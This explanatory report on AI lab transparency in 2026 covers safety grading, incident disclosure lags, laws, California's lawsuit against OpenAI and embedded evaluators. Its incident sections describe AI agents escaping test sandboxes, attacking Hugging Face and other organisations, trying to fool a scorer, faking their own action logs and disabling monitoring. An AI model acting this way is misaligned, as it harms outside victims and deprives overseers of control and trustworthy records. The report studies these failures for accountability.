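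Testing the models directly avoids this problem, because an outside group can do it without the developer's help once a model is on sale. The institute's current harms domain includes four sets of such tests, two of them from Stanford. Alibaba's models did better on them than reviewers had expected. The company got a C- in that domain but an F for risk assessment, which depends much more on what a company publishes. So a secretive developer isn't necessarily selling an especially unsafe product. But outside groups can't test a model that a company only uses internally, and reviewers warned that a model with good scores can still seriously harm users.

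### Does an advocacy group's index deserve trust?

The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The indicators in its AI Safety Index include whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement calling for this ban and whether it answered the institute's survey. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Krueger has called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous".

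He also said that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is". The institute's own evidence partly contradicts this, because Amodei has publicly put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. People could reasonably criticise him for building the technology anyway, but it's hard to accuse him of hiding his view of the risk.

In the institute's defence, outside experts assign the grades, and readers can check the evidence they used, including the companies' survey answers. Endorsing the statement also doesn't seem to help a company's grade much. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign it, and Z.ai got a D-. Since neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's leader signed, the indicator can't explain why Anthropic finished ahead of OpenAI.

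The institute's choice of domains has a larger effect. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall grade, which someone who thinks the danger is remote would object to. Leaving it out would raise Anthropic to about 2.9 (B-) and OpenAI to about 2.4 (C+), but the top four companies would stay in the same order. The claim that no company does better than a C+ therefore depends on the institute's decision to include existential safety.

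### Judgement and paperwork

Small changes in grades are unreliable because reviewers have discretion in how they grade. Google DeepMind's grade for information sharing rose from a C to a B- in 2026, even though the company still published neither its system prompts nor a behaviour specification. An industry group that includes Google had also just opposed an AI safety bill in Illinois. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on the higher grade or a new panel member was more generous. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

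A fixed checklist would be more consistent than expert judgement, but it can be too rigid. Stanford's scorers gave Meta no point for an informative figure on computing power because it wasn't in the required form. Experts can give credit in such cases, and they can also mark down a company whose conduct contradicts a good written policy. A gap as large as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of a few hundredths of a point does not.

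A more serious objection is that companies can improve their grades by publishing documents. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and publishing a safety framework comes first for several of them. A framework is useful because it gives outsiders a promise to check. But Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from a C+ to a B- even though reviewers in the same edition criticised the company for giving up its unilateral pledge to pause. The rise may have been very small, as the earlier score of 2.65 was just short of a B-. Reviewers praised the new version's detail and its provisions for outside review, which seem to have made up for the weaker promise.

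Answering the survey may also improve a company's grade for information sharing. Meta responded in 2026 after not doing so in 2025, and its grade rose from a D- to a D+. xAI stopped responding, and its grade fell from a C to a D. Both companies changed in other ways, so the survey explains at most part of these shifts.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also accepts that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. This is especially hard for Chinese companies, which publish fewer voluntary policies and may rely more on complying with government rules. The institute gives reviewers a summary of those rules, but DeepSeek's F is still good evidence only that the company publishes little about safety, and weaker evidence that it does little about it.

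High grades need the same caution. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best scores, yet their agents carried out the summer's break-ins. Companies with worse grades may have had similar incidents without noticing or reporting them. If so, better monitoring and disclosure would raise the leaders' grades in the index but also make them look less safe in the news.

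## Incident records: what came out, when, and who revealed it

The public learned about the best-documented AI incident of 2026 from its victim. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into part of its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company didn't yet know whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the system was its own.

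Companies gain little from disclosing incidents, so how quickly they disclose them is a fairly good test of their openness. The incidents themselves are evidence about carelessness.

Other incidents became public over the following months. The table lists those with enough dates to estimate a disclosure lag, in the order they happened. Dashes mark missing dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When those affected heard | When the public heard, and from whom | Disclosure lag |
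|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July, from Anthropic | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini | May | – | – | September, from journalists, before Google confirmed it | 3–5 months |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | 26 May | About 26 May | – | August, from OpenAI | Over 2 months |
| OpenAI agents and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | 84 days until the government heard |
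| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face noticed by itself; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 days, or 10 until OpenAI's admission |
| An OpenAI agent gets round controls in training | 20 September | – | – | 25 September, from OpenAI | 5 days |

Meta had a case in August, which isn't in the table because it lacks separate dates for the event and the announcement.

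The two most recent incidents have the shortest lags, but that doesn't show that companies have become quicker to disclose. A list made in December can't include a September incident that its developer doesn't announce until January.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on keeping them off the internet. The models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on the test.

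Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only for research and never planned to release, so it would probably never have had a system card. This is close to people's fear that labs are building powerful AI out of sight, but the model doesn't seem to have been far more advanced than OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use and which also took part in the attack.

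The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that its staff had several earlier chances to step in:

- **26 May:** Agents in research runs reached the internet without permission. At around this time, an internal team saw some of this happening, and saw that agents were leaving messages for one another.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
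- **5 July:** After a system failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **19 July:** Another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own network, led to an investigation that uncovered the link to Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others.

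The lag therefore depends on what counts as discovery. Once OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, which is about as fast as anyone could ask. But the public learned of the late May behaviour only in August, more than two months after an internal team noticed it. The first lag is the fairer test of whether OpenAI hid the attack, though the warnings in May and June are better evidence of whether it was careful enough.

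After reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. This is good evidence that OpenAI wasn't hiding the attack at that point. The account comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face would know if it were false.

OpenAI's first public account was slightly more favourable to the company. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert on 19 July was internal, but it did not point to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection after it found some of Hugging Face's credentials, asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair.

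California later sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives an opposing version of events. It states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because each company had part of the evidence and neither could identify the attacker alone.

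### Why OpenAI found out so late

OpenAI's main explanation is that it monitored the wrong activity. It had long used automated monitors to read models' reasoning and actions, but mostly when staff used the models for coding, and much less in research tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

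News of the problem also spread poorly within OpenAI. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered, though another OpenAI team had seen it in May. The company says such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its response to the July system failure supports that explanation. OpenAI told the software's maker about a flaw on 6 July, a day after staff began investigating, so it evidently had a working procedure for reporting faulty products but not an equally good one for dealing with agents that exploited them.

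OpenAI resumed the tests two days after taking a compromised system offline, which looks hasty in hindsight and is what critics of racing would expect. But staff may simply have believed that they had fixed the problem. Only internal records from the time could show whether OpenAI kept the tests running because of its rivals.

### The other incidents

The Medicare case is more troubling than the Hugging Face attack in one respect, because the Australian government heard only on 10 September about an incident on 18 June involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face had caught its intruder without OpenAI's help. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. An organisation that hasn't noticed an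 intruder can't check its records or warn anyone until the developer tells it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in October that the company was continuing a broad review of its models' past activity and had notified affected organisations. So some of the 84 days may have passed before OpenAI knew about the case. If it found the case only in the review that followed its admission of 21 July, it waited at most 51 days to pass on the news. The two dates alone don't show whether OpenAI was late to discover the case, which would be a failure of monitoring, or late to give notice of it, which would be a failure of openness.

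Anthropic announced its three breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. The company attributed them to badly configured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That explains how the models came to attack real organisations, but not why the earliest case, from April, only became public at the end of July. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check its own records. If so, the victim's announcement indirectly exposed Anthropic's incidents as well as OpenAI's. The count of three was incomplete. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

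Google confirmed its Gemini case in September, four months after it happened, and only after the press had reported it. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* lists Google with Anthropic and Meta as companies that have disclosed attacks by their own models, but confirming a published story takes much less openness than announcing one. Google may have been preparing an announcement, or may have thought the event too minor to need one. Meta's August disclosure is more like Anthropic's. KPBS reports that both companies said they had found their systems breaking into places they shouldn't be.

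OpenAI has also voluntarily disclosed incidents that had no obvious outside victim. In the week of its admission, it published a post on the safety of models that work on long tasks, describing incidents with a model it had deployed internally. In September it released six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

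These reports are evidence against the charge that OpenAI is secretive, but the July post, though true, could have led someone who read nothing else to think the company handled its internal models much more safely than it did. The post described safeguards for deployed models. OpenAI then admitted that same week that it had deliberately left those safeguards off in the test that led to the attack.

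### Victims, journalists and companies

Victims can disclose incidents very quickly. Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days after it ended. By 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had reported that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had published its technical account of the attack by 28 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its own.

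A victim can also confirm or contradict what the developer says. OpenAI claimed that its agents had only been trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Hugging Face did not seem to want to excuse the attack, but by then it was working closely with OpenAI on the investigation and had received special access to OpenAI's cybersecurity tools.

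But victims see only their own side of an attack, and many won't notice one at all. Hugging Face, an AI company, detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. A local government office or a small software firm probably couldn't have done that.

Journalists can publish what neither the victim nor the company wants known, but what they find depends on which insiders are willing to talk. The Gemini case might have stayed private without journalists, and it took at least three months to reach the public.

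The developer has by far the most information and is usually the only possible source on incidents that stay inside its own systems. Between 9 and 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator control of parts of it. Hugging Face couldn't have known about that attack, but OpenAI described it publicly. OpenAI also disclosed the decision not to stop the test on 27 June, which was at least as embarrassing as the attack.

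The developer also chooses what to leave out. OpenAI's report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1". The company may have asked not to be named, but without a name, outsiders can't ask it for its own account of events, as they could ask Hugging Face.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited the testing organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's report, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

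METR's findings changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. METR found that agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would reject answers produced that way. They tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and this led to the attack. Both are forms of cheating, but deceiving the scorer is more worrying than stealing answers for anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe.

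The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained entries that agents had faked, all on a small scale. So even the raw evidence about an incident may not be fully reliable.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis. It had good access to the material it came to study, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. When METR pointed out gaps in the first batch, OpenAI invited it back and provided more. There was still too much for the researchers to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

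The limits on METR's scope are more serious. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The review didn't cover the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. There is therefore strong independent evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which is what matters for judging whether the company was secretive or careless.

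OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR had privately given the company more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but could publish only 30 word for word and had to paraphrase others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

METR's researchers say, with unusual frankness, that a subtler pressure affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions, and the report contains plenty that is unflattering to OpenAI, but needing the company's permission to return still weakens an investigator's position.

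METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred during training. It also wants them to run experiments that remove parts of the data to see which parts produced the behaviour. This would be much more intrusive than the August investigation, and companies are likely to resist it because they guard their training data closely.

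### Why the record is only a minimum

OpenAI told California officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of those cases were public when the state sued in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If these figures are right, the company had publicly disclosed about a third of the cases it knew of.

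The 80 incidents come from the company's own reports, and IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been small. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face, and only "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. That could be consistent with the figure of 80, since an agent can escape its limits without accessing anyone's account. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it is without descriptions of the other 53 or more incidents.

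It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face is one of the 80, but it involved about 700 agents and, according to the state's complaint, 17,600 separate actions. A company that counted each agent's break-in separately would have a far longer list than OpenAI's for the same events.

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happen, what share of them anyone notices, and what share of those somebody reveals. The following invented figures show how misleading that number can be.

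| | Incidents | Share noticed | Share of those revealed | Public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 90% | 75% | 27 |
| Company B | 100 | 30% | 20% | 6 |

Company B has more than twice as many incidents as Company A, but looks several times safer to a newspaper reader. So OpenAI's long list doesn't show whether its agents misbehave more or less than Google's or Meta's. Nobody knows how many incidents those companies have had or how hard they have looked for them.

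OpenAI's wider monitoring is meant to notify staff of worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. It should raise the company's incident count even if its agents behave exactly as before, so the comparison will get worse for a while.

The incidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Attacks are more likely to come out when the victim has good enough security to notice them, and incidents inside a lab come out only if the lab or an employee discloses them. xAI, DeepSeek and many other developers don't appear in this record, which could mean that their agents are better controlled, less capable or less closely watched.

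Pusateri complained that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. He has a point, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have acknowledged their own incidents. But the state argues that the full extent of the harm is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The gap between 27 and 80 gives that argument some support.

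The lawsuit also shows the risk a company takes by being open. California's evidence includes OpenAI's own October report that its agents could disable monitoring. The state would have had no such report to cite against a lab that found the same thing and didn't disclose it.

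## What the law makes developers disclose, and what outside inspectors see

When the law makes every developer report its incidents, a company that is open about its own is at less of a disadvantage. By December 2026, both California and the European Union had such laws in force. Regulators learn much more from these laws than the public does. However, an AI agent could still escape during a test without the law requiring anyone to report it.

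### Duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and explains how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

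Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This duty comes closest to addressing the fear of powerful AI being built in secret, because it applies even if a model is never released publicly. But the state gets only the company's summary of its own assessment, and SB 53 doesn't let officials test the model themselves.

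All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework.

The EU's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation for the authorities. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

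A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only when doing so helps assess or reduce risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

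| Information | What the public gets | What only an authority gets | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California) | The framework, with redactions | – | Before the company's first release under it, then yearly review |
| Report on a new model (California) | The report, with redactions | – | By release |
| Risks from internal use (California) | Nothing | A summary of the company's assessments | Normally every three months |
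| Critical safety incidents (California) | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | The company's report | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Training data (EU) | A summary | Further documentation on request | When the model goes on the market |
| Framework and model report (EU Code) | At most a summary | The full documents | Model report by release in most cases |
| Serious incidents (EU Code) | Nothing by default | The company's report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

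None of these deadlines requires a developer to tell the victim. The Australian government did not hear for 84 days that OpenAI's agents had accessed its Medicare portal, and a report to a California office would have warned it sooner only if officials there had passed it on. Data breach laws may require a company to warn the victim, but they cover personal data, not every kind of intrusion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike the California and New York laws, Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits, starting in 2028.

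### What compliance has revealed

SB 53's narrow definition of an incident probably explains some of what stayed private in 2026. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get round their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

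OpenAI probably didn't have to report most of the 80 or more times it lost control of its agents, since no public account of them mentions an injury. It may not have had to report even the attack on Hugging Face. The state learned the total through the Attorney General's contact with the company, and his lawsuit made it public.

Publishing a framework gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denies this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Because of SB 53, the dispute is about a possible fine as well as a broken promise. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because it could compare OpenAI's published framework with the company's published information about the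 model.

The law also makes vague promises safer for a company than precise ones. The Attorney General can penalise a company that breaks a commitment in its framework to pause at a defined level of danger, but a breach is much harder to prove if the framework says that the company will weigh the circumstances. Less than two months after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the law contributed.

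The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Blankvoort and colleagues found that three large developers had published none. At the time, the European Commission could not yet impose fines, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information from a company, but the answers go to the Commission, so outsiders have little way to judge their quality.

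### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as the defendants and notes that no court has tested the allegations.

California makes separate claims about carelessness and secrecy. On carelessness, it alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen a flawed test environment for models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

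The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. KPBS reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

The case rests on laws that are older and broader than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning its conduct endangers the community at large, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them, the Associated Press reports. General laws suit the complaint about carelessness because SB 53 mostly governs what a developer publishes and whether it keeps its promises, and sets no minimum standard for isolating a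 model during a test.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report it invited, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

The complaint describes that engagement very differently. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA, the state says OpenAI sent little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages to outsiders. The state also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents.

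If the state is right, this would be stronger evidence of secrecy than a gap in a system card. A company can plausibly worry that publishing a figure will help its rivals, but that is a poor reason to withhold it from an investigator who can keep it confidential. However, a company that expects a lawsuit will usually volunteer little, whether or not it has anything to hide. This dispute should be easier to settle than most, because the court can compare what the state asked for with what OpenAI sent.

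Bonta also blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". For now this is a prosecutor's opinion, but if the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal records showing whether competition influenced the decision to resume the tests in July.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

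- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. The audit reports go to the board, which may help directors supervise executives, but the public sees them only if a company chooses to publish them.

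Administration officials clarified the timetable when they met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor but not to finish a serious audit, so meeting the December deadline will show only that the companies have hired one.

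The government has been secretive about its own inspections too. In June, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary process for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). IAPP reported in September that the White House had given a few technology companies an outline of the process but had not released the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them under freedom of information law. Without the details, outsiders can't judge how much reassurance a government review should provide.

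### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and laboratory planning, among other things. In 2026, evaluators also began working inside the AI labs.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside inspectors access. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic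 removed.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

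These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first sought. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Outside pressure seems to have helped, but METR also had unusually strong bargaining power because few organisations can do this work.

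METR had reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports before this arrangement. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, notes that the report relies heavily on evidence that isn't public, such as internal tests of AI research skills and a survey of how staff use the models. METR tried to mark where this evidence influenced its conclusions, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report. The public therefore gets a second opinion from reviewers who have seen more of the evidence, but can't check that evidence itself.

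### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that these organisations' work is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
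| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | – |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Lessons from work that is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's six-person team will spend four months inside OpenAI. It will check four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting controls and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unflattering. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

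That rule protects the public from gossip and misunderstandings, but also makes it harder to report things only employees know. An evaluator can find a failed test in the records, but is much less likely to find a record of a manager telling someone not to run a test.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that. They are short pilot projects, the evaluators can't read staff discussions on the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

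Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made much the same criticism. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They have first-hand knowledge but also an obvious grievance. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more nervous about talking to the evaluators.

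OpenAI presents the four agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi thinks that is plausible. The accord requires so little that the same project can satisfy it and still fall short of what Altman promised. These are only the first projects, though. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow a six-week assessment with a longer one in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect model release decisions.

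### Who pays the inspectors

An evaluator that depends on a lab for money has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the evaluation. Anthropic has also discussed arrangements in which nonprofits use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The nonprofits can afford this only if they have other donors. The nonprofit METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

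Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Faculty may still do good technical work, but a harsh report could cost Accenture, its parent company, much more than an evaluation fee.

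Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also in question. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but thezvi thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. That is less of a problem if people treat the project as technical help for OpenAI rather than as an audit.

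### Federal bills

Congress has not yet made any of this compulsory. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a risk-based national framework. The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later substantial changes to a model as well as the original training run, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

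Developers would have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. An independent organisation, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, would assess each company's practices. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

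The bill would also close the gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. A loss of control would count even if it hurt nobody. A model deceiving people to get around its developer's controls would also count, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. Under these rules, OpenAI might have had to report many of its 80 cases.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement but not the whole bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, organised a letter to Senate leaders calling for mandatory, independent audits, because voluntary ones "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The group also criticises the FRONTIER Act because it would override state AI laws indefinitely and leave the first decision on releasing a dangerous model to its developer.

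Other proposals deal with narrower problems or are less developed:

- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a government centre track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems.
- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which is not yet a bill, would require audits before release and give qualified testers the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.
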